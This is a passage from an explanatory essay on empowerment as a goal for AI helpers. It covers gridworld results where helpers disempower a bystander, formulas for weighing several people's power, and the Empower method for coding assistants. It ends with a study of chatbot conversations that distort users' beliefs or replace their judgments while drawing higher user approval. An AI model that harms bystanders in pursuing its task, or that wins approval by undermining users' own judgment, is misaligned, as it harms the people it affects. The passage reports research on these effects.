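The table also counts the layouts with losses but doesn't give the size of those losses. If even the smallest loss counts, a helper with no systematic effect on the bystander would show a loss in about half of the layouts by chance. Most of the rates between 43% and 61% are close to that, so they are weak evidence that helpers generally harm bystanders. The 96% rate is strong evidence of harm in that setting. The rates of 27% and 31% suggest that the empowerment helper usually left the bystander no worse off than a random helper did.

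The program's method of estimating empowerment is also limited. It fixes one agent's first action, has every agent, including the helper, move at random after that, and records where that agent is after three steps. The result depends mainly on how open the agent's surroundings are at that moment, rather than on what the trained helper is about to do. On a large open floor with four possible moves, the first of three random steps gives about 0.62 bits of information about the final position, compared with about 0.31 bits in a corridor.

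Freezing also lasts exactly three steps, so a bystander that has just been frozen scores zero, the same as one walled in permanently. The score doesn't reflect losses that take longer than three steps to appear, such as a blocked exit on the far side of the room, until the bystander gets close.

The leader and the bystander are programs that never adapt, whereas a person whose way was repeatedly blocked would complain, wait or find another route. The layouts are also unlike typical shared spaces, because the generator always boxes in the leader at the start and the helper has to move boxes in a room of 25 cells, with few places to put them. The table omits how much each helper benefited the leader, so it can't show whether the empowerment helper was gentler on the bystander while being equally useful, or was simply less useful.

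### Maximizing empowerment for both

One remedy is to reward the helper for the bystander's empowerment as well as the leader's. Yang and colleagues tested this *joint empowerment*, the equally weighted sum of the two agents' empowerment, in 110 other layouts where agents had to pick up a key before they could enter their goal. The ordinary empowerment helper disempowered the bystander in 106 of these. With joint empowerment, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of those 106 layouts and did not change significantly in the rest. The bystander's reward increased, but the leader's fell significantly.

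The remedy therefore works in about half of the cases, and it leaves the leader worse off. That may be acceptable for a robot in a hospital corridor but not for a wheelchair assistant that someone has bought. Equal weights are only one choice, and Yang and colleagues offer no principle for choosing others. The helper would also need to know what actions each bystander can take, which becomes harder as the number of bystanders grows.

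A plain sum also allows the helper to sacrifice one agent if the other gains enough. It prefers 5 bits for the leader and none for the bystander to 2 bits each. Heitzig and Potham propose a different way to combine people's power:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where I is each person's power in bits, the sum runs over everyone affected, and ξ sets how strongly the measure protects the least powerful. With ξ = 1, an even split of 2 bits each scores 1, while 5 and 0 score about −0.04. With ξ = 2, taking someone's power from 1 bit to zero is never worthwhile, however much three other people with 1 bit each would gain.

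This formula was designed for power over goals rather than empowerment, and it has not been tested in Disempower-Grid. It would prevent the worst trades, but it would probably still leave the leader worse off, because no formula can let two agents use the same narrow passage at once.

### Language-model assistants

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies empowerment to coding assistants, with the aim of stopping them from writing long blocks of code based on a wrong guess about what the programmer wants. The method, Empower, trains an assistant to write the obvious part and then stop.

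The training procedure needs only a collection of existing programs. It cuts a program at a random point, and a language model estimates how likely each next piece of text is. The assistant then learns to produce the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold. Suppose the next four pieces have probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.6. The running products are 0.99, 0.94, 0.85 and 0.51, so with a threshold of 0.8 the assistant learns to write the first three pieces and leave the fourth to the programmer.

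The method is connected to empowerment by the limit described earlier, that effective empowerment can't exceed the entropy of the next action. If an observer can easily predict what a programmer will type, typing it gives the programmer little influence over the result, so the assistant may as well do it. Unpredictable text may also have little influence, though, as with an arbitrary variable name. The method can also be justified without empowerment, since an assistant should stop when it is unsure what comes next.

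Ellis and colleagues first tested Empower on 554 competition problems, with language models playing the programmer. They compared it with untrained assistants and assistants trained to write continuations of fixed or random length. With a small Llama model as the assistant and Gemma 3 as the programmer, the pair solved 17.6% of the problems using Empower, compared with 7.0% using the best alternative. With a larger Llama model as the programmer, the figures were 28.2% and 17.0%. The tables don't include a programmer working alone, so they don't show how much Empower helped compared with no assistant.

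In a study with 18 people, 78% said they would rather use Empower than an untrained assistant limited to 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per suggestion. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which assistant was which. People accepted 8.1% of Empower's suggestions and 6.2% of the other assistant's. But Empower made fewer suggestions per person, about 208 compared with 333, so people accepted about 17 of its suggestions and 21 of the other's. They also deleted fewer characters per accepted suggestion with Empower, 9.6 compared with 12.9, though its suggestions were only about half as long. The study is good evidence that people prefer an assistant that interrupts less. The reported results don't include whether people solved the problems faster or more often.

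Users' preferences may be a poor measure of whether an assistant leaves them in control. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude, looking for ones that could distort users' beliefs, replace their own value judgments or lead them to act against their values. The researchers call this disempowerment potential, which is a different concept from mutual information. Users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more disempowerment potential.
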